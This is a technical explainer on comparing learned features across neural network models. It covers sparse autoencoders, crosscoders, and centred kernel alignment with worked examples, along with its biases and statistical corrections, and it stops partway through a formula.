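# Comparing features across model architectures with centred kernel alignment and crosscoders: what similarity scores show about universal features

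## What it means to compare features across models

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, try to work out what these activations represent. For example, some activations in an image classifier rise when a curve crosses part of the picture, and some in a language model rise when the text is in French. Researchers who compare features across models ask whether networks that differ in size, design or random starting point learn to detect the same properties of their input. The hypothesis that they do is called universality.

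Whether features are universal affects how researchers should spend their time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Zoom In* that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. If universality were mostly false, they would have to limit themselves to a handful of important models. Comparing features also matters for safety. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* how an auditor who can match a new model's features to its predecessor's can concentrate on what has changed. The two main tools for these comparisons are centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives one similarity score for two whole sets of activations, and crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for several models at once. People read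 the results of both as degrees of sameness, but "sameness" can refer to several quite different claims.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and has each layer add its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Layers also contain neurons, units that each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. A model's representation at a chosen layer is a table with *n* rows and *d* columns, where each row holds the *d* activations recorded at that layer for one of *n* inputs.

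A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the *d*-dimensional space in which each row of the table is a point. Under this assumption, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. If a passage is French to degree f₁ and legal in tone to degree f₂, its vector contains f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the directions for those two features.

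In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when every feature was always present, but stored more, with some interference, when each feature was rarely present. Superposition can make a model harder to interpret because a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

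To pull such mixtures apart they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions that the latents write. Training minimises

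‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

Many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that networks really consist of such parts. Bricken and colleagues left open whether they do or whether the parts are just a convenient description after the fact. A dictionary can also miss features that the model has. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English text represent language-specific features weakly or lose them altogether, so it trains SAEs on many languages. If a dictionary has no latent for a French-specific feature, the model may still represent that feature.

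### Why coordinates do not line up

The seventh column of one model's representation need not mean the same thing as the seventh column of another's. Even within one architecture, one can swap two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and get a network that behaves identically. The residual stream allows more freedom, because one can rotate the whole space, and every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In practice, the coordinates are slightly less arbitrary than this suggests. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. But that gives no reason to expect two models to represent the same features along the same coordinates.

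Comparing features is even harder when models differ in design. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined the Pythia family of language models, which ranges from a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons to one with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. Most neurons in the largest model therefore can't each have their own counterpart in the smallest. Models from different families may also split text into different tokens. Pythia's tokenizer splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it, but another tokenizer might not, so the tenth token in one model may not match the tenth in the other. Lindsey and colleagues point out that when models have different numbers of layers, it may also be unclear which layers to compare.

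Every method of comparison therefore depends on the choice of inputs, positions and layer. The inputs matter because a French feature has no effect on a comparison that uses only English text. Researchers can compare models token by token, which requires a way to align the tokens, or average over a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues averaged when they searched for language neurons, and they warn that averaging cannot distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

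The last choice is which transformations to ignore when deciding whether two representations are the same. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "admissible transformations" for these. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method, ignores any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions more than others. A comparison of individual neurons ignores only their order and perhaps their scale. The more transformations a method ignores, the more easily two models will score as similar. A very flexible map fitted to few inputs will match almost anything, so the fit has to hold on inputs that weren't used to produce it.

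### Where the idea came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) posed the question in nearly its modern form in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using the same architecture but different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they then found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some units had nearly perfect matches, but 17% of units in the first convolutional layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

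This failure came partly from requiring one-to-one matches. Li and colleagues also predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty for using many units. This worked well in the early layers, with an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different axes. For example, one network might cover the variety of human faces with six units and another with five, so one-to-one matching would leave one unit unmatched. In the third to fifth layers, even an unrestricted sum predicted poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

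Olah and colleagues hypothesised that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors in four vision architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), along with units that respond where fine texture borders a smooth area. In InceptionV1, the evidence for the curve detectors went well beyond correlation, because the incoming weights implemented a recognisable procedure for finding curves, and later units used the result to detect circles and spirals.

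Even so, they called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They also objected to earlier work on correlated neurons, because a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated but still be importantly different features. They wanted to see it shown that particular features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same weights connect them.

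### Four claims about a French feature

Suppose that two language models, A and B, read the same set of English sentences translated into ten languages. Someone who says that both models have learned a French feature, or more broadly that their representations agree, could mean at least four things.

The geometry claim is that A and B assign the same similarities to pairs of inputs. CKA measures this agreement. The claim does not concern individual neurons or latents. For French sentences, it is true if they lie close together in both models, at the same relative distance from their translations. It is false if A groups sentences by language while B puts each French sentence next to its English original.

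The readout claim is that if a linear formula can recover some information from model A's activations, another linear formula can recover it from model B's. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The claim holds for French if a probe on each model can tell which unseen sentences are French, and fails if the best linear probe on B does no better than guessing. But a classifier using only word counts could also identify French, so two successful probes are weak evidence that the models have much in common. They are also weak evidence that either model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues caution that probing gives limited insight into causation.

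The firing claim is that an individual neuron or latent in A and one in B respond to the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that respond almost only to French. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found language-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took each latent's mean activation in one language and subtracted its mean over nine others.

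Features with the same label can still behave differently. The Pythia neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, whereas the French latent in Gemma 2 2B responds less to a French noun when a Spanish phrase precedes it. Mixed inputs, such as a French surname in an English news story, can reveal these differences. If A's unit fires there and B's does not, the claim that they fire on the same inputs is false at that level of detail, even if both units classify whole documents well. The claim can also fail because B spreads its response to French across several units. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the latent that ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish, so a search for a single French latent in B might not find a good match.

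The causal claim is that the two features have the same effect on their models' behaviour. Researchers test it by removing the feature (ablation) or adding its direction to the activations (steering), then observing the model's output. For French, the claim is true if removing the feature worsens prediction of French text to a similar degree in both models while sparing other languages, and if steering pushes both models towards French output. When Deng and colleagues subtracted the activations' component along the top two latents for a language, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose far more in that language than in others. *LangFIR* (2026) reports selective damage in Llama 3.1 8B for German, Portuguese, Polish and Chinese. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), boosting several such latents at once could shift a model's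 output towards the chosen language.

These experiments select latents within one model at a time. They support a modest version of the causal claim, that in each of several models, processing a particular language depends on some part of the model, but they do not show that these parts correspond in detail.

### Which claims imply which

If two representations have exactly the same geometry, the readout claim holds. Let X and Y be the representations from A and B, with the mean of each column subtracted. XXᵀ is the table of dot products between A's centred representations of the inputs. If XXᵀ is a positive multiple of YYᵀ, the columns of X and Y span the same space, so for every readout w on A there is a readout v on B such that Xw = Yv.

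This guarantee does not hold when models agree only approximately, as real models do. Suppose A's activations vary equally along 100 uncorrelated directions, only one of which encodes whether a sentence is French, and B is a copy of A without that direction. No linear probe can detect French in B, yet the CKA between A and B is still about 0.995. Conversely, two models can support exactly the same linear readouts and still have different geometry. If we stretch the French direction tenfold in a full copy of A, every linear readout still works with adjusted weights, but the similarities between sentences now depend largely on whether they are French.

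If a French latent in A matches one in B, French can be read from both models, because an SAE latent is a linear readout with a threshold. But even if every latent in A had a partner in B that fired identically, the geometry could differ, because the angles between latents' directions need not be the same in both models. If the French and Spanish directions are at right angles in A and 30 degrees apart in B, a French and a Spanish sentence will have more similar representations in B than in A. These angles do not affect whether a crosscoder matches two features because, as Lindsey and colleagues explain, it counts features as the same if they activate on the same data points, whatever their directions. Matching geometry does not guarantee matching neurons either. A rotated copy of a representation has exactly the same geometry, but may have no neuron that matches one in the original.

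None of this settles the causal claim, because two models might have identical representations at one layer while only A's next layer uses the French direction. Similar effects also do not entail similar firing. A unit that responds to the English instruction "answer in French" and a unit that responds to French text could both make French words more likely. If a feature's causal role includes the conditions under which it normally fires, the causal claim implies the firing claim, which in turn implies that this one property can be read out of both models. It still does not imply that the two representations have similar geometry as a whole.

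The Pythia neurons fire similarly but have unequal effects. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a single French neuron at zero, the loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The individual neuron therefore matters less in the larger model, but the French feature may matter just as much, because the larger model has more than forty times as many neurons and others may serve the same function. Testing this would require removing all of the larger model's French neurons together.

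## How centred kernel alignment measures similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) directly tests only one of the four claims, the geometry claim that two models assign the same similarities to pairs of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed using CKA on neural networks. It is now one of the most commonly used measures of representational similarity, according to *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for these measures.

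Neuroscientists already used a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare how brain regions respond to the same stimuli. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points out that both methods essentially compare the same two tables of similarities. The formula for centred kernel alignment came from research on kernels, functions that assign a similarity to any two inputs. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh used it in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) to choose kernels whose similarities agreed with the labels they wanted to predict.

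### From activations to a score

Let X and Y be the representations of the same *n* inputs in models A and B, which can have different numbers of neurons. For example, suppose the inputs are four sentences, one about a cat and one about a court, each in English and in French. Model A has two neurons. Its language neuron outputs −2 for English and +2 for French, and its topic neuron outputs −1 for the cat and +1 for the court. Model B has the same two neurons with the sizes swapped, so its language neuron outputs ±1 and its topic neuron outputs ±2.

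The first step is to centre the columns by subtracting each neuron's average activation, which is already zero in the example. Without centring, if both models added a large constant vector to every activation, all pairs of inputs would look similar in both models and the score would approach 1 whatever else the models represented. Cortes and colleagues found that centring also mattered for choosing kernels. On five datasets, the correlation between a kernel's centred alignment and its accuracy was at least 0.94, but without centring it was −0.45 on one of them.

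Multiplying each centred table by its own transpose gives two *n*-by-*n* tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of a model's activations for two inputs. In model A, the English cat sentence scores 5 with itself, −3 with its French translation, 3 with the English court sentence and −5 with the French court sentence. In model B, the corresponding entries are 5, 3, −3 and −5. The English cat sentence is therefore closer to the other English sentence in model A, but closer to its translation in model B.

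To compare the tables, multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the results:

⟨K, L⟩ = K₁₁L₁₁ + K₁₂L₁₂ + … = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ)

In the example, each row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the four rows sum to 128. Dividing this sum by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

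That total grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides it by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The squared entries of each table in the example add up to 272, so CKA is 128/272, or about 0.47. If we treat each table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is essentially how *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it.

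The same score can be calculated from neurons instead of inputs, because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖². This gives the cross-covariance form:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one neuron in A and one in B. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries over all pairs of neurons. In the example, the two language neurons contribute 8² = 64, the two topic neurons contribute another 64, and the mixed pairs contribute 0, so the total is again 128. CKA lies between 0 and 1 because its numerator is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, and because it is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1.

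This version is called linear CKA because it measures similarity with an ordinary dot product. One can use another kernel, such as the radial basis function (RBF), which shrinks towards zero as two activation vectors move apart and so can emphasise close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default.

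### Which transformations change the score

Rotating a representation means multiplying X by a matrix R for which RRᵀ is the identity. The table of similarities becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the score stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation. Multiplying all activations by a number α multiplies the table by α², which cancels in the last step.

Other linear maps change the score. If A's topic neuron doubles its output, model A's activations become ±2 for both language and topic, and its CKA with model B rises from 0.47 to 0.86. But if the next layer halved the weights it applies to that neuron, the model's behaviour would not change. One might therefore want a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear map.

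Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has this property. It finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no dimensions remain. The similarity score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. CCA gives tiny, noisy directions as much weight as large ones, so Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA). SVCCA first keeps only enough principal components, the directions of greatest variance, to explain 99% of each representation's variance, and then applies CCA to those components.

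Raghu and colleagues treated a layer as the subspace its neurons span rather than as a list of neurons, and they had some evidence to support this choice. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they kept only the 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer that SVCCA ranked highest. The network's accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 dimensions, whereas a subspace built from individual neurons needed many more dimensions to do as well.

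Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not be invariant to every invertible linear map, and their Theorem 1 gives the clearest reason. Suppose that a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and that the rows of X are linearly independent, as are the rows of Y. Then there is always an invertible matrix A such that XA = Y. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give X and XA the same similarity to any third representation Z, so it cannot distinguish X from Y. This is a practical problem because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set.

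The theorem does not apply when there are many more inputs than neurons, but Kornblith and colleagues had other objections. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and in simple linear models it learns along high-variance directions first. They also found that networks with different random starting weights developed similar large principal components. If the size of a direction is consistent across networks, a measure that discards it loses information. This is a good reason to pay attention to size, but small directions can still matter, because a later layer can apply large weights to a small signal.

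A similarity measure could go further than CCA and ignore any invertible transformation, linear or not. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, whatever their geometry. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information, a measure of this general kind, because every layer of an invertible network retains all the information in the input. The first and last layers would count as equivalent, even if a simple classifier could predict the correct answer only from the last.

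### Matching layers, architectures and datasets

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, leaving out the output layers. They reasoned that a good measure should pick the layer at the same position. Random guessing would do so about one time in nine.

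| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| HSIC without normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA | 9.9–15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA | 1.4–10.6% |

Linear regression here predicts each neuron in one layer from all the neurons in the other. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the correlated directions that account for more of the original activations. The ranges cover two ways of averaging the correlations. Kornblith and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none recovered the order of the layers.

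The gap was much smaller for transformers. The same researchers trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that reads the English text, on 75,804 tokens. Every measure did reasonably well. Linear CKA matched between 73.6% and 95.6% of sublayers, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded the activations. CCA with squared correlations matched between 87.8% and 95.3%, and beat linear CKA at three of the four places. CCA probably did better here than on the convolutional networks because there were far more tokens than neurons, so Theorem 1 did not apply. Its failure on those networks therefore doesn't show that it fails in general.

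The test also provides only limited evidence of universality. A layer is matched correctly if its counterpart scores higher than the other layers, which can happen even when the two share only part of their content. CKA's 99.3% is the share of layers it matched correctly, not a measure of how similar the layers were.

Kornblith and colleagues then compared networks with different designs. CKA matched layers in a sensible order between networks of different depths, with and without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). The extra layers in a deeper network seemed to fit between those of a shallower one. The other measures found no meaningful correspondence between a plain ten-layer network and a 14-layer residual network. Wider layers had more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1 as width increased, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths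 than later layers did.

They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later layers were less similar. Similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, so the architecture alone could not explain the similarity between trained networks. This comparison is a useful baseline, but it does not show how much of the remaining similarity comes from showing both networks the same pictures.

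To find which parts of two networks' representations agreed, Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of one network's similarity table and checked whether the other network's table stretched them in the same way. The second table did so for the largest components, but these spanned far fewer dimensions than the layer had. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 units, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Both networks had learned to sort the images into those ten classes, which requires roughly that much agreement. However, class membership cannot fully explain the similarity, because in a separate experiment the average of the CKA scores calculated within each class was similar to the score for all the images together.

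### Why the largest directions dominate

The reason for this pattern becomes clear if we write CKA in terms of principal components. For model A, let λᵢ be the *i*th eigenvalue of XXᵀ, which is proportional to the variance along the *i*th principal component. Let uᵢ be the corresponding eigenvector, which records where each input falls along that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for model B. Kornblith and colleagues show that

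CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between a component in A and a component in B. CCA with squared correlations sums these terms without the eigenvalues and divides by the number of dimensions. CKA weights each term in proportion to the product of the two components' variances, so a component with 100 times the variance of another in both models counts 10,000 times as much.

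In an invented example, two models share one direction with a variance of 100, and each model also has 50 private directions with a variance of 1, which are uncorrelated with everything in the other model. The numerator of CKA is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the denominator is 100² + 50 × 1² = 10,050. CKA is therefore about 0.995, although 50 of each model's 51 directions, and a third of its variance, have no counterpart in the other model.

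In the swapped variances example, both models represent the same two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1 in model A and 1 and 100 in model B. The numerator is 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200, and the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001. CKA is therefore about 0.02, even though the models share every feature.

The older measures give quite different answers for the same examples:

| Measure | Mostly private | Swapped variances |
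|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| Linear regression (share of variance predicted) | 0.67 | 1 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.02 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance kept) | 0.02 | 0 |

SVCCA gives 0 for the swapped variances because the larger feature alone accounts for just over 99% of each model's variance. The preliminary step therefore discards the smaller feature in each model, leaving two unrelated features. All of these numbers are correct, since each measure quantifies something different, but in both examples CKA is a badly misleading guide to how many features the two models share.

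Real networks can come close to the mostly private example. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) calculated CKA between all pairs of layers within individual image classifiers. Very wide or deep networks contained long blocks of consecutive layers with very high scores. A single principal component explained most of the variance in those layers, and when the researchers removed it, the pattern almost disappeared. The high scores did reflect some redundancy, because the network lost little accuracy when they deleted some of these layers. But the dominant component differed from one training run to the next. Between networks with different random starting weights, these layers were highly dissimilar, while layers outside the blocks still showed some similarity.

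Other studies confirm that small principal components have little effect on CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows mathematically that when one component is replaced with random values of the same variance, the change in CKA depends on the square of that variance. The change in another measure, the normalised Bures distance, depends on the variance itself. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) removed principal components from an image classifier's activations until the difference on each measure exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starts. On average, this required removing 99% of the components for CKA and 90.25% for the measure the paper proposes.

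Variance unrelated to the task can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers the CKA between them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned different features.

### CKA as agreement between linear readouts

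Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA to the readout claim. Choose a target z, which assigns a number to each input, such as a positive number to French sentences and a negative one to the rest. Then find the weights w that maximise

zᵀXw / n − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards a readout Xw that follows the target z, and the second penalises large weights with strength b. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz. The same procedure on model B gives a readout proportional to YYᵀz. The dot product of the two readouts measures how well they agree.

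If we repeat this for many random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs, the average agreement is proportional to tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of CKA. Normalising this average gives exactly the CKA score, so linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between the two models' best readouts when large weights are penalised.

CCA fits the same framework, but it penalises the size of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, so amplifying a faint signal adds no extra penalty. The dispute over linear invariance then depends on whether later layers can easily use low-variance directions. CCA's penalty is more realistic if they can, and CKA's is more realistic if large weights are hard for a network to learn or maintain.

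The penalty also explains the low score in the swapped variances example. An ordinary linear probe can recover both features equally well from either model. But with CKA's penalty, the readout from A mostly follows one feature and the readout from B mostly follows the other, so the two readouts rarely agree.

CKA averages over random targets, which include every arbitrary way of labelling the inputs, so it gives no special weight to the properties that researchers care about. Harvey and colleagues suggest fixing the target in advance and comparing the two readouts for that target alone. For the French feature, this would be a much more direct test than CKA. They also give formulas for the targets on which the readouts agree most and least, which would show how far agreement can vary from the average.

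Harvey and colleagues are cautious about inferring function from geometry. They cite *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), which studied networks that process their input step by step. Networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but had different geometry. Both CKA and SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture, so those scores alone would not have revealed the similar dynamics.

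### What scores of 1 and 0.9 imply

A CKA of exactly 1 means that the angle between the two similarity tables is zero, so one table is a positive multiple of the other. We can then turn one representation exactly into the other by rotating it, possibly reflecting it, and rescaling it uniformly. If one model has fewer neurons, we first add columns of zeros to its representation so that the widths match. The exact match between representations holds only for the tested inputs.

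A score of 0.9 guarantees much less. It corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and tables with this many dimensions can still differ in many ways at that angle. If we extend the mostly private example to 1,111 private directions in each model, CKA is still 0.90, even though 92% of each model's variance is now private. Models that share every feature can also score about 0.90, for example if they have two features whose variances are 1.6 and 1 in A but 1 and 1.6 in B. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual way of calculating CKA can also inflate the score when there are few inputs.

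Harvey and colleagues use the Procrustes distance to make the gap between near-agreement and a near-match precise. This distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation. They prove that if it is small, the average difference between readouts must be small too. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. In the mostly private example with 50 private directions, that difference is spread evenly over 100 dimensions. If we scale each representation to a total variance of 1, the average squared difference between readouts is only 0.004, but the squared Procrustes distance is 0.67, a third of its maximum value of 2. No rotation can remove that third, because it is the share of each model's variance that the other model lacks.

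## What survives when alignment scores are corrected and tested

Researchers estimate CKA scores from a limited number of inputs, and the estimate can be high even when two representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wide representations score well above zero by chance, and researchers often report the best score from many pairs of layers, which raises the score further. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so these effects can look like evidence that models converge on the same features as they grow.

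### Chance similarity in wide representations

Suppose X and Y each have *n* rows (inputs) and *d* columns (neurons), and every entry is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The two models share nothing, so CKA should be 0. But its numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², sums d² squared entries, one for each pair of neurons. Each entry is a sum of *n* random products, with mean 0 but expected square *n*, so the numerator is about nd².

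In the denominator, XᵀX has *d* diagonal entries of about *n*, whose squares add up to n²d, and nearly d² other entries with an expected square of *n*, which add another nd². The same holds for YᵀY, so the denominator is about nd(n + d), and

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.5 if they have 1,024 neurons each and 0.8 if they have 4,096 each. Reducing the 0.8 to below 0.05 would take about 78,000 inputs. When the widths differ, the chance score is roughly the geometric mean of the two models' separate chance scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) takes this approximation from earlier statistical work. With 1,024 inputs and widths of 768 and 4,096, it gives 0.59.

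In a space with many dimensions, independent random vectors are almost at right angles, so each input is much more similar to itself than to any other input. Both similarity tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This makes them resemble each other, even though the diagonal contains no information about how different inputs relate.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance score. The same calculation then gives r / (n + r), where r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the effective number of dimensions and the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. In the earlier mostly private example, where each model has 50 private directions, r is 2.2 and the chance score for 1,024 inputs is 0.002. Width therefore contributes almost nothing to that example's misleading score of 0.995.

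Width also inflates the score when some of the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two models that each mix a shared random signal with private noise. For a fixed number of inputs, their CKA approaches 1 as the width increases, whatever its true value *c*. The expected score is roughly (nc + d) / (n + d), which gives these values for 1,024 inputs:

| Neurons in each model | True CKA of 0 | True CKA of 0.25 |
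|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

At 4,096 neurons, a real similarity of 0.25 moves the score by only 0.05.

Width bias may have affected a comparison of English sentences with their Italian translations. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) recorded activations in the language model DeepSeek-V3 and represented each sentence in three ways: by its last token, by the average of its last 20 tokens, and by those 20 tokens' activations joined end to end. With the joined version, which is 20 times as wide, CKA was very high in the first layers, while two other measures showed little similarity there. Width bias would produce this pattern. It could also have contributed to Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider image classifiers have more similar layers.

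### Two ways to correct a score

One correction removes the diagonal. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two similarity tables with their diagonals set to zero. An unbiased estimate of the HSIC, the quantity in CKA's numerator, is

[tr(K̃L̃) + S(K̃)S(L̃) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K̃L̃) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where S adds up all the entries of a table. The second and third terms do the work of centring without bringing the self-similarities back. Using this estimate in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that researchers had continued to publish results with the uncorrected score.

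Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. When they shuffled the brain data, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one, uncorrected CKA dropped slightly for functional MRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the data in the correct order, debiased CKA was slightly positive for functional MRI and still showed no similarity for MEG. Without the shuffled comparison, the uncorrected scores would have looked like evidence that the classifiers matched both kinds of recording.

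The permutation calibration of Gröger and colleagues turns this kind of shuffling into a correction. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the score *s* for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in model A is paired with a random input in model B, and calculate the score again. Repeat this K times, where K is between 200 and 500.
3. Pool the K shuffled scores with *s* and find the 95th percentile, τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
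4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as *s*, counting *s* itself. Shuffling keeps each model's geometry and breaks only the correspondence between the two models, so the shuffled scores are what models with these geometries would get by chance, and a perfect match still scores 1.

In the signal-and-noise example, the shuffled scores barely vary, so τ is close to d / (n + d). Using this value in step 4 corrects both 0.63 and 0.85 to 0.25, the true value. Gröger and colleagues also found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA in simulations with and without a real signal. When they tested pretrained image models from two families on the same 1,024 images, the threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

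Permutation works for any bounded similarity measure without a new derivation. But it assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the data consist of several frames from each video, the shuffle has to keep each video's frames together. It also tests only against the absence of any relationship, so it does not remove similarity that both models get from the structure of the inputs.

Neither correction makes CKA unbiased in the strict sense. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance instead of a ratio:

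CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

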